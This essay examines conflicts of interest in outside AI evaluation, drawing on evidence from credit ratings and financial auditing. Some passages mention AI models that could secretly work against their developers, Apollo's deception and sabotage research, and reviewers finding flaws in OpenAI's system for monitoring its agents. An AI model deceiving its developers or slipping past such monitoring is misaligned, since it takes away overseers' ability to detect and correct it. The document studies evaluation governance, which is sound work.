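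The agency made the largest adjustments to CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA shares. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest shares, the model supported 42.6% on average, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the largest shares, the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

The agency had also relaxed the standard itself. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its requirement for AA. Griffin and Tang calculate that both departures together left the average AAA tranche with only the protection the agency's standards required for BBB. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in their sample remained.

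Every rating in the sample came from an issuer-paid agency, so the study cannot isolate the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang did test some innocent explanations, and found that neither the experience of the CDO's manager nor insurance and other protections for investors accounted for the adjustments. Mistakes by agency staff probably contributed to the wider failure. deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, cites studies that attribute at least some of the bad ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to such mistakes. But honest mistakes should have lowered AAA shares about as often as they raised them.

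CDO issuers also had far more choice than companies selling ordinary bonds. The bank arranging a CDO often made a particular rating a condition of the sale. It had free access to the agencies' software, so it could work out the probable result before asking for a rating. If it disagreed with an agency, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. Moody's and S&P published ratings of corporate bonds even when the issuer hadn't hired them, but the details of a CDO were private, so an agency that had lost the work couldn't easily do the same.

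Issuers could affect ratings without leaving an agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that CDO tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated AAA defaulted more often than those that only one had. If issuers had only been shopping for the best rating, the tranches with a single AAA should have been riskier, because another agency might have refused to rate them so highly. Each agency also tended to adjust its ratings upward when its competitor made more lenient assumptions. The agencies seem to have matched each other's leniency to avoid losing clients.

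Evidence from corporate bonds also suggests that letting issuers choose their rating agencies is a separate problem from having them pay. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* compares agencies that issuers generally pay, and finds that new bonds are more likely to have ratings from agencies with a favourable bias towards the company. Issuers often delay less favourable ratings until after they have sold the bond. Both effects are strongest for complex bonds. Investors partly protect themselves by demanding higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings, though Strobl and Xia found no sign that yields reflected the conflicts they measured. Several earlier studies that Becker and Milbourn cite found no shopping for favourable ratings in corporate bonds, so the size of the problem there is uncertain.

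Complexity also seems to limit what reform can achieve. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018) found that changes in ratings became more informative after the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, but found no such improvement for bonds that were costly to analyse and had low credit risk.

In these studies, S&P's ratings rose a little when it began charging issuers. The large distortions came where clients could also choose between agencies, knew what rating to expect and were selling something hard to value. None of the studies covers an agency assigned by a public board, as the US Senate proposed in 2010.

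### The case for keeping issuers as payers

Issuer-paid ratings still contain a lot of information. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank that defends issuer payment, points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. An investor who used ratings only to choose between two CDOs would have done better with them than without them.

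That defence concerns the order of the ratings, but many investors and regulators also rely on a grade meaning the same thing for every type of security. Treasury & Risk's *big spenders rank higher* (2011) reports a study of securities that Moody's had rated A over 30 years. None of the government bonds defaulted, compared with 1.8% of corporate bonds and 27.2% of securities backed by mortgages and other loans. The collapse in house prices would have caused some of those defaults even if the ratings had been honest, but a fifteenfold difference is hard to reconcile with an A meaning the same thing for corporate bonds and loan-backed securities.

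Issuers also pay for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, where the record is much better, so payment by the rated party does not inevitably ruin a rating. A study by Covitz and Harrison of the years 1997 to 2002, cited by Becker and Milbourn, found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. Companies publish their accounts, the agencies have rated them for decades, and no single issuer provides much of an agency's income. A company also can't escape a bad rating by refusing to pay for it.

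Reputation offered less protection in newer markets. In June 2007 a Bear Stearns analyst reported S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues". The following month, according to deHaan, the agencies began the mass downgrades of mortgage securities and CDOs that helped set off the financial crisis. White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* reports that the US government did not sue S&P for fraud over its 2004 to 2007 ratings until February 2013.

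Charging investors also has serious problems. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts 2019) presents a model in which investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but can't take over the market. Investors have to pay for a rating before knowing whether it will be useful, and others can benefit without paying. Issuers and their agencies also respond to the competition. Society may end up worse off because two agencies do the same work.

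Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. Insurers need more capital to hold bonds with low ratings, so an insurer gains from a bond that pays the high interest of a risky investment but has the rating of a safer one. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) finds that Egan-Jones gives more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, and that the relationship is stronger for the kinds of bond that insurers usually buy. The result suggests that Egan-Jones caters to its subscribers much as other agencies cater to issuers.

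A large subscriber may also have an interest in a particular company's rating. An investor who owns the company's bonds would prefer a high rating, while one who has bet against the company would prefer a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports at least three instances in which someone told Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, what position a client held. That doesn't prove that he changed a rating, but an agency that didn't know its clients' positions could not have deliberately favoured them.

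### What AI evaluation shares with the worst failures

AI evaluation resembles the rating of CDOs more than the rating of ordinary corporate bonds. AI systems are new and change quickly, so evaluators have little past experience to check their methods against. Losing one of the few large developers would hurt an evaluator more than losing one corporate issuer would hurt Moody's. Developers can try out published tests in private, just as banks could run the agencies' software. An evaluator that a developer turns away often can't evaluate the system on its own.

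Some differences between credit ratings and AI evaluations favour AI. A CDO often couldn't be sold without a particular rating, whereas a developer can generally release a model without a favourable outside report, so a lenient evaluation is less useful to the developer. An investor who relied on a rating might also look only at the letters, while AI reports usually describe tests and arguments in detail, which gives a careful reader a better chance of noticing a weak argument.

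Leniency is also harder to detect in AI evaluation than in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang could compare 916 ratings with the output of a rating model and then with later downgrades. AI developers release only a few major models a year, and most evaluators have no fixed formula against which their judgments could be checked. Bonds also have market prices, and *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) shows in a theoretical model that trading in credit risk can make agencies more accurate by exposing their errors. No comparable market exists for the risk that a particular AI model is dangerous.

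Like Egan-Jones, an AI evaluator could work without an invitation, testing models whose developers hadn't hired it. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can check some claims about its abilities and safeguards, and the evaluator chosen by the developer might be more careful because its findings could be contradicted. But outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally unless the developer gives them access.

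## Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators today

Only a few developers take part in outside evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a few government agencies as evaluators, along with specialized private organizations such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular. Little has been published about how these evaluators work, so the paper relies in places on its authors' own experience.

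According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge the safeguards on those systems.

### A map of evaluators and their funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the broadest picture of who evaluates AI systems. Developers publish reports called system cards with new models. The paper lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each one to the organization that carried it out and to that organization's funders.

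Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per system card. The same few evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes mainly from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. This pattern is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

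Concentrated funding makes evaluators less independent of one another than their number suggests. If one large donor lost interest, several evaluators could shrink at once. Donors with similar ideas about what is dangerous may also leave the same risks unexamined. The concentration doesn't show that evaluations are lenient, because few donors fund research on severe risks from AI, and the same donors would probably recur even if every grant came without conditions.

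The map would miss any outside evaluation that a developer preferred not to mention, because developers write their own system cards and decide which evaluations to cite. Citation counts also don't measure depth, since a test that took an afternoon could count as much as one that took a month.

The researchers note that they could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Some of the undisclosed funding may be deliberately kept private. METR (2026) has a confidentiality policy with six levels, which covers its funding and its relationships with developers as well as access to unreleased models. Evaluators probably find a payment from a developer more awkward to reveal than a grant from a foundation, so developers may fund more of the field than the map shows.

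### Where the money comes from

METR has unusually strict rules about money. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and says it has never taken funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

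METR no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies either. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, once described a looser policy, under which METR would accept such donations if the donors ranked below senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so many of these donors could have had a financial interest in METR's findings.

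In August 2026, METR reported roughly $71 million in commitments made over six months. Donors may pay this over several years, so it isn't directly comparable with a year's income. Still, a sum that size weakens the argument that only developers can afford serious evaluation.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), is funded by donations and by work for AI developers. Since 2022 it has received about $50 million in donations for which it publishes an amount. Nearly $48 million of that came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which makes Epoch an extreme example of the concentration that the mapping found. Epoch lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among the organizations it has worked with. It tries to charge them at least as much as industry consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidize its clients.

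Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says this would give it more money in a future where its work matters most. Because the portfolio is diversified, any one company's share price probably has little effect on Epoch. But an evaluator that wanted to look entirely disinterested would avoid these stocks.

Commercial evaluators raise money from investors or charge their clients. Vals AI, a startup that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Investors' money lets a young company turn down a client it distrusts, but the investors will eventually want a profit. The company's independence will then depend on whether its revenue comes from developers or from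 the businesses that buy AI.

It is less clear what developers pay Irregular and Apollo Research. OpenAI named both among its outside testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), where Irregular appears under its earlier name, Pattern Labs. Apollo specializes in detecting deception and sabotage by AI models. Its page *Scheming research* lists assessments that developers have included in their system cards, such as one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Apollo has also done joint research with OpenAI, whose models it assesses.

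Accenture has other business with Anthropic besides its evaluation work. In December 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture to evaluate its models, the two companies set up a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude (Anthropic, 2025). About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on the model. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it now sells services built on Claude, so a finding that damaged Claude's reputation could also damage Accenture's business. This relationship would be hard to reconcile with the September letter from AI researchers, which said that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

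Taxpayers fund the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, but both still need developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both as voluntary. Under one of them, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a computer for its user. CAISI later found two security flaws that it at first thought harmless, then combined them with another attack that worked about half the time. A government team can therefore find serious problems in a product when the developer gives it early access.

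### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch's FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, became a well-known example of what can go wrong when a developer pays for a test. Epoch released it in November 2024, and in December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better on it than earlier models. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but this became public only around the turn of 2025.

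OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch would check results on a separate set of problems OpenAI had not seen. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But people who read about o3's score in December had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to many of the solutions.

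In most disputes about AI evaluation, the evaluator has too little access to the developer's work, but the FrontierMath dispute was about the developer having too much access to the evaluator's. An evaluator that has to please a client may find it as hard to withhold information from that client as to demand it.

Epoch now promises to disclose any sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. It still works with OpenAI, and their 2026 projects include an audit of FrontierMath's data. Disclosure lets readers discount a result if they think the sponsor influenced it, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount it.

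Anthropic has also offered money to outside groups that build evaluations, as The Stack reported in *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. A developer that funds new tests influences which dangers others learn to measure, even if it never sees the answers.

### How evaluators depend on developers without a fee

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" A nonprofit that charges nothing still has to consider whether such a report will lose it access to the systems it evaluates.

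METR publishes a list of its risk assessments. It labels 19 of the 22 entries since March 2023 as partnerships with a developer. The other three, all from 2025, cover DeepSeek models and the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download and run those models, so METR needed no permission. An evaluator without an invitation usually has to wait until the release to test a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

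A developer that invites outside evaluators usually also sets their timetable. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as release candidates. But METR complained that it had too little time with o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Both accounts of the access may be accurate, since an evaluator can receive an early version of a model and still have little time to study it.

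The free computing power METR receives includes tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge for using their models. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would also make much of METR's other work more expensive.

People move between evaluators and developers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* notes that Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. She has said that the pay AI companies offer makes it hard for METR to recruit. Working at a developer gives evaluators knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. It may also make them more lenient toward former colleagues or possible future employers, but nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

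Developers can also limit what an evaluator publishes. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site and that the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions.

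A reader of such a summary cannot tell how much is missing. METR obtained better terms for a review of four developers earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's experience is probably the best evidence against the fear that evaluators lose access when they criticize a company. In May 2026, METR wrote that part of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). It objected that Anthropic had relied too heavily on an internal survey with a small sample and crude questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. OpenAI also invited METR back after the summer review found flaws in its monitoring system.

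These examples involve METR, the most prominent evaluator, though, and a developer that dropped it after a harsh report would attract a lot of attention. A developer could stop inviting a less well-known organization without anyone noticing. The same problem affects any study of published evaluations, because evaluators that were never invited back don't appear in them.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

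Evaluators who work inside a developer also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation.

Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied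 that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied it and called the stated reason for the dismissals a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the full statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside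 safety organization.

Both sides seem to agree that contact with outsiders played some part. They disagree about whether the researchers broke any rule and whether that was the real reason for their dismissal. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let others judge, and the researchers can't easily prove that they leaked nothing. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may be unable to explain those reasons without revealing more secrets.

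Whoever is right, the dismissals could make employees more cautious. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties, CNBC reported. An employee who knows about a problem may keep quiet if the rules on speaking to an evaluator are unclear. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day.

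### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic chose the evaluators and divided them into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-level access and have similar rights to publish, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains.

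METR is the only evaluator on the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools much like what the company's own risk teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

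These terms are much stronger than those of OpenAI's summer pilot, and they appear to have been hard to negotiate. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison works for access but not for appointment, because a bank cannot choose its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind their methods. Six people would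 struggle just to read all the documents that an employee of a frontier developer can open.

SecureBio's position on the first tier shows how access can become a reward. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. Anthropic may only want to see whether SecureBio does good work and keeps secrets, but SecureBio knows that Anthropic will read its findings before deciding whether to grant these, and that it needs Anthropic's permission to publish the findings.

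### OpenAI's agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord. Each covers a different task, and the terms vary.

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Six of its researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers' access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

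Apollo will publish two reports, under rules quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because it dislikes the finding. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

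Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week. Apollo could report the failure if it found the gap in the system's records, or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said. The rule guards against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over facts that exist only in its employees' memories.

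METR has more freedom within a narrow subject. It will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to date using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, using saved versions of the model from that run and records from OpenAI's monitors. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It will work under the terms on team approval and redactions set out in Transluce's announcement.

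Goodfire fits least well with the idea of an outside evaluator. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that OpenAI's money doesn't easily sway Goodfire, but OpenAI might again want to buy the company.

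The table compares the two companies' terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR uses its own funds; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR and Transluce take no fee; unclear for Apollo and Goodfire |
| Access to employees | METR can talk to staff much as a colleague would | Apollo can interview staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Who can publish | METR without approval; SecureBio only with approval | Apollo and Transluce publish their own conclusions |
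| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories; METR can criticize them | OpenAI can request them; Apollo can explain their effect |
| Who can end the arrangement | Unclear | Apollo's pilot lasts four months; early termination unclear |

The last row may matter most. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports protects a report that METR has already written. If Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, METR has reason to worry about how the company will receive its next report. In the honesty condition, r would then stay above zero even though Anthropic does not pay METR.

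It is also unclear who would settle a dispute over a redaction. METR can complain publicly that Anthropic stretched one of its redaction categories, and Apollo can explain how a missing passage affects its argument. Neither company seems to have named a neutral person who could read the passage and decide.

### The gap between OpenAI's pledge and its terms

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, was one of the researchers who thought the November terms fell short of Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". She told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", and that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Such conversations, she said, help evaluators discover what they have missed. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team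 has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, and thought the agreements might well satisfy the White House accord. But he agreed that they fell short of the September pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

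The critics seem to be right about the pledge. An employee who needed approval to talk to most colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would not have ordinary employee access, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise in its reply. But narrow access can be enough for some questions. METR may learn more about one training run from its checkpoints and records than from months of reading Slack, but it is much less likely to hear about a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreement. Apollo has promised to list in its reports the questions it could not assess, which should give outsiders some idea of how much the limits mattered.

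## Rules for evaluators whom the client still hires

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed let each developer choose its evaluators, but are meant to limit what it can do to them afterwards. Financial audit in the United States has worked on the same principle since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the Act restricts the relationship. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

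Each safeguard mainly changes one or two terms of the honesty condition, rV > qL, where r is the risk of losing the client, V is the value of the client's future business, q is the chance of exposure, and L is the loss from exposure.

| Safeguard | What the rule requires | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Lowers r |
| Ban on other services | The auditor can't sell the client bookkeeping, valuations, design of financial systems or several other services | Lowers V |
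| Partner rotation | The partner in charge leaves the client after five years | Lowers V for the partner |
| Firm rotation (European Union only) | The whole firm leaves after a maximum term | Lowers V, and r near the end |
| Cooling-off period | A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the past year | Lowers V for individual auditors |
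| Inspection | The PCAOB examines some of each firm's audits and can punish the firm | Raises q and L |

### Who hires the auditor, and what else it can sell

An audit committee consists of directors who have no management job at the company. It can stop a chief executive from replacing an auditor who has questioned the accounts. That should lower r, but probably not to zero. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, cite research suggesting that auditors still risk dismissal when they report weaknesses in a client's internal controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate.

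An AI developer could have independent directors choose its evaluator, instead of the managers preparing a release. This would probably help less than it does in audit. Shareholders lose money when accounts are false, so the directors who represent them have good reason to want a strict auditor. Most people a dangerous model could harm own no shares in the developer, whose shareholders may gain from an early release.

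The ban on other services addresses cases like Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron. Under the ban, an auditor that displeases its client can lose only the audit, though that can still be worth a lot. A similar ban in AI would probably stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while selling services built on Claude. It would not change METR's main reason to stay on good terms with developers, which is access to their models.

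A cooling-off period makes evaluators wait before working for a client, so they have less reason to favor it in the hope of a job. Under the American rule, a company that makes one of its auditors its finance chief before the period ends has to find another audit firm. Koivula and Tlaie list later jobs, equity and bonuses as possible conflicts of interest for AI assessors. An AI rule would have to cover ordinary researchers as well as executives, because researchers are the ones developers most want to hire. But the field is small, and a long waiting period could deter good researchers from becoming evaluators.

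### Changing auditors in Italy

Pettinicchio (2020) explains in *Empirical evidence* that American rules require only the partner to be replaced, while European rules require both the partner and the firm to be replaced. A new partner may notice things the last one missed, but still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Under firm rotation, no firm can keep a client beyond the maximum term. Near the end of that term, r falls to zero because the firm will lose the client whatever it reports.

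Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, so it offers the longest record. Clients appointed a firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, up to a limit of nine years. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) expected auditors to be more lenient in the first two terms, when they could still hope for reappointment, than in the third. They judged audit quality by how cautious the client's accounts were. According to a Bocconi University summary, quality was best in the third term.

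Rotation seems to have considerable drawbacks. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* that a new firm charged 16% less than normal in its first year, even though it worked 17% more hours. Its later fees were abnormally high and more than made up for the discount. The quality of audited earnings was also lower in the first three years after a change than later.

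Both studies found better audits late in the auditor's relationship with the client, but their results support opposite policies. A fixed limit on the relationship helps if auditors improve because they can no longer win reappointment, but it loses valuable knowledge if they improve because they have learned how the client's business works. Auditors also have the most experience in their last term, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

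Other research doesn't settle whether mandatory rotation is worthwhile. Corbella, Florio and colleagues (2015), in *Audit firm rotation, audit fees and audit quality*, noted that earlier studies had found no consistent link between rotation and audit quality. Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015), in *The audit mandatory rotation rule*, reviewed evidence from several countries and concluded that nobody had shown that the benefits outweigh the costs. Their review appeared in a journal published by an institute of EY, one of the firms that rotation would force to give up long-standing clients, but its conclusion fits the rest of the evidence.

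Rotating evaluators would be a poor fit for AI at present, because there are few of them and each new one would need months to learn how a developer's systems work. One long, nonrenewable term might be better, since the evaluator would have time to learn the systems and no reason to please the developer to win a renewal. But the developer would still choose the successor, and an evaluator that hoped to work for other developers would still care about its reputation with them.

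### What PCAOB inspections change

Inspection works even if the client keeps all its power over the auditor. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose audits that look risky, examine the riskiest parts and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They don't usually redo the audit, as a full back-check would.

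DeFond and Lennox studied 13,933 auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls for 2010 to 2013. In 2010 the PCAOB had told its inspectors to examine this part of the audit more closely. The share of inspected audits with faults in this part rose from about 4% to 33% at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most large companies.

The study tested whether a firm became stricter after a critical inspection report, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. The chance that a firm would give a client an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% after a report with few faults (the 10th percentile) to 5.2% after one with many (the 90th).

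After critical reports, auditors were more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were wrong, as later corrections showed, so the result probably didn't come from auditors becoming harsher with everyone to protect themselves. Fees also rose at the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests those firms were doing more work.

The improvement started from a very low base. Among Big Four clients with materially wrong accounts, auditors gave 3.8% an adverse opinion on internal controls in 2010 and 9.0% in 2013, so in 2013 they still missed or excused the weakness in about ten cases out of eleven. In 2005, under an older and more expensive audit standard, 19.9% had received adverse opinions.

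DeFond and Lennox also had no uninspected firms for comparison, because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits companies listed in the US. They cite an earlier study of smaller firms that found no significant link between inspectors' criticisms and auditors' later warnings that a client might fail, though inspectors rarely criticized that part of an audit. Another study found that firms didn't lose much market share after a bad report. The pressure may come mostly from inside the firms, where a bad inspection can hurt an auditor's pay and chances of promotion.

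More frequent inspection may also help. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* suggests that clients of annually inspected audit firms outside the Big Four may get better audits than clients of firms inspected every three years, but pay significantly more. But the annually inspected firms are larger, so the difference may have little to do with how often inspectors visit.

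Inspection is less effective when auditors can guess which work the inspectors will choose. Audit firms' internal inspections are often predictable. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* finds that teams put extra effort into the audits that are later inspected. They return to their earlier level of effort after a good rating but work harder on that client's later audits after a bad one.

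An inspector can become lenient too. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Had the earlier trend continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. The firms may have improved that quickly, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge findings before publication, and the process is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many findings the board removed.

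An inspector of AI evaluators could read their test records and drafts to check whether they support the published conclusion. This would take much less time with the model than repeating the evaluation. It could expose an evaluator that softened its findings, but it would be less likely to reveal a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for.

### What AI evaluators promise voluntarily

No inspector of this kind exists for AI evaluators, who rely mostly on disclosure. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions for evaluators about conflicts of interest. The Forum is an industry group whose chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce. Several organizations have adopted the standard voluntarily.

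METR's disclosures show how much an evaluator can reveal about its ties to AI companies. Besides its free computing power, METR disclosed in one report that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees, according to NPR. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy that balances "required skills and potential bias".

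Financial audit has stricter rules on financial ties. Auditors can't own shares in a client, even if they disclose it. The closest equivalent in AI is the set of conditions in the researchers' September letter, which nobody enforces. Disclosure also does little to protect evaluators from poor working conditions. SecureBio could tell the public how little time it had to test Astra, but doing so didn't get it more time.

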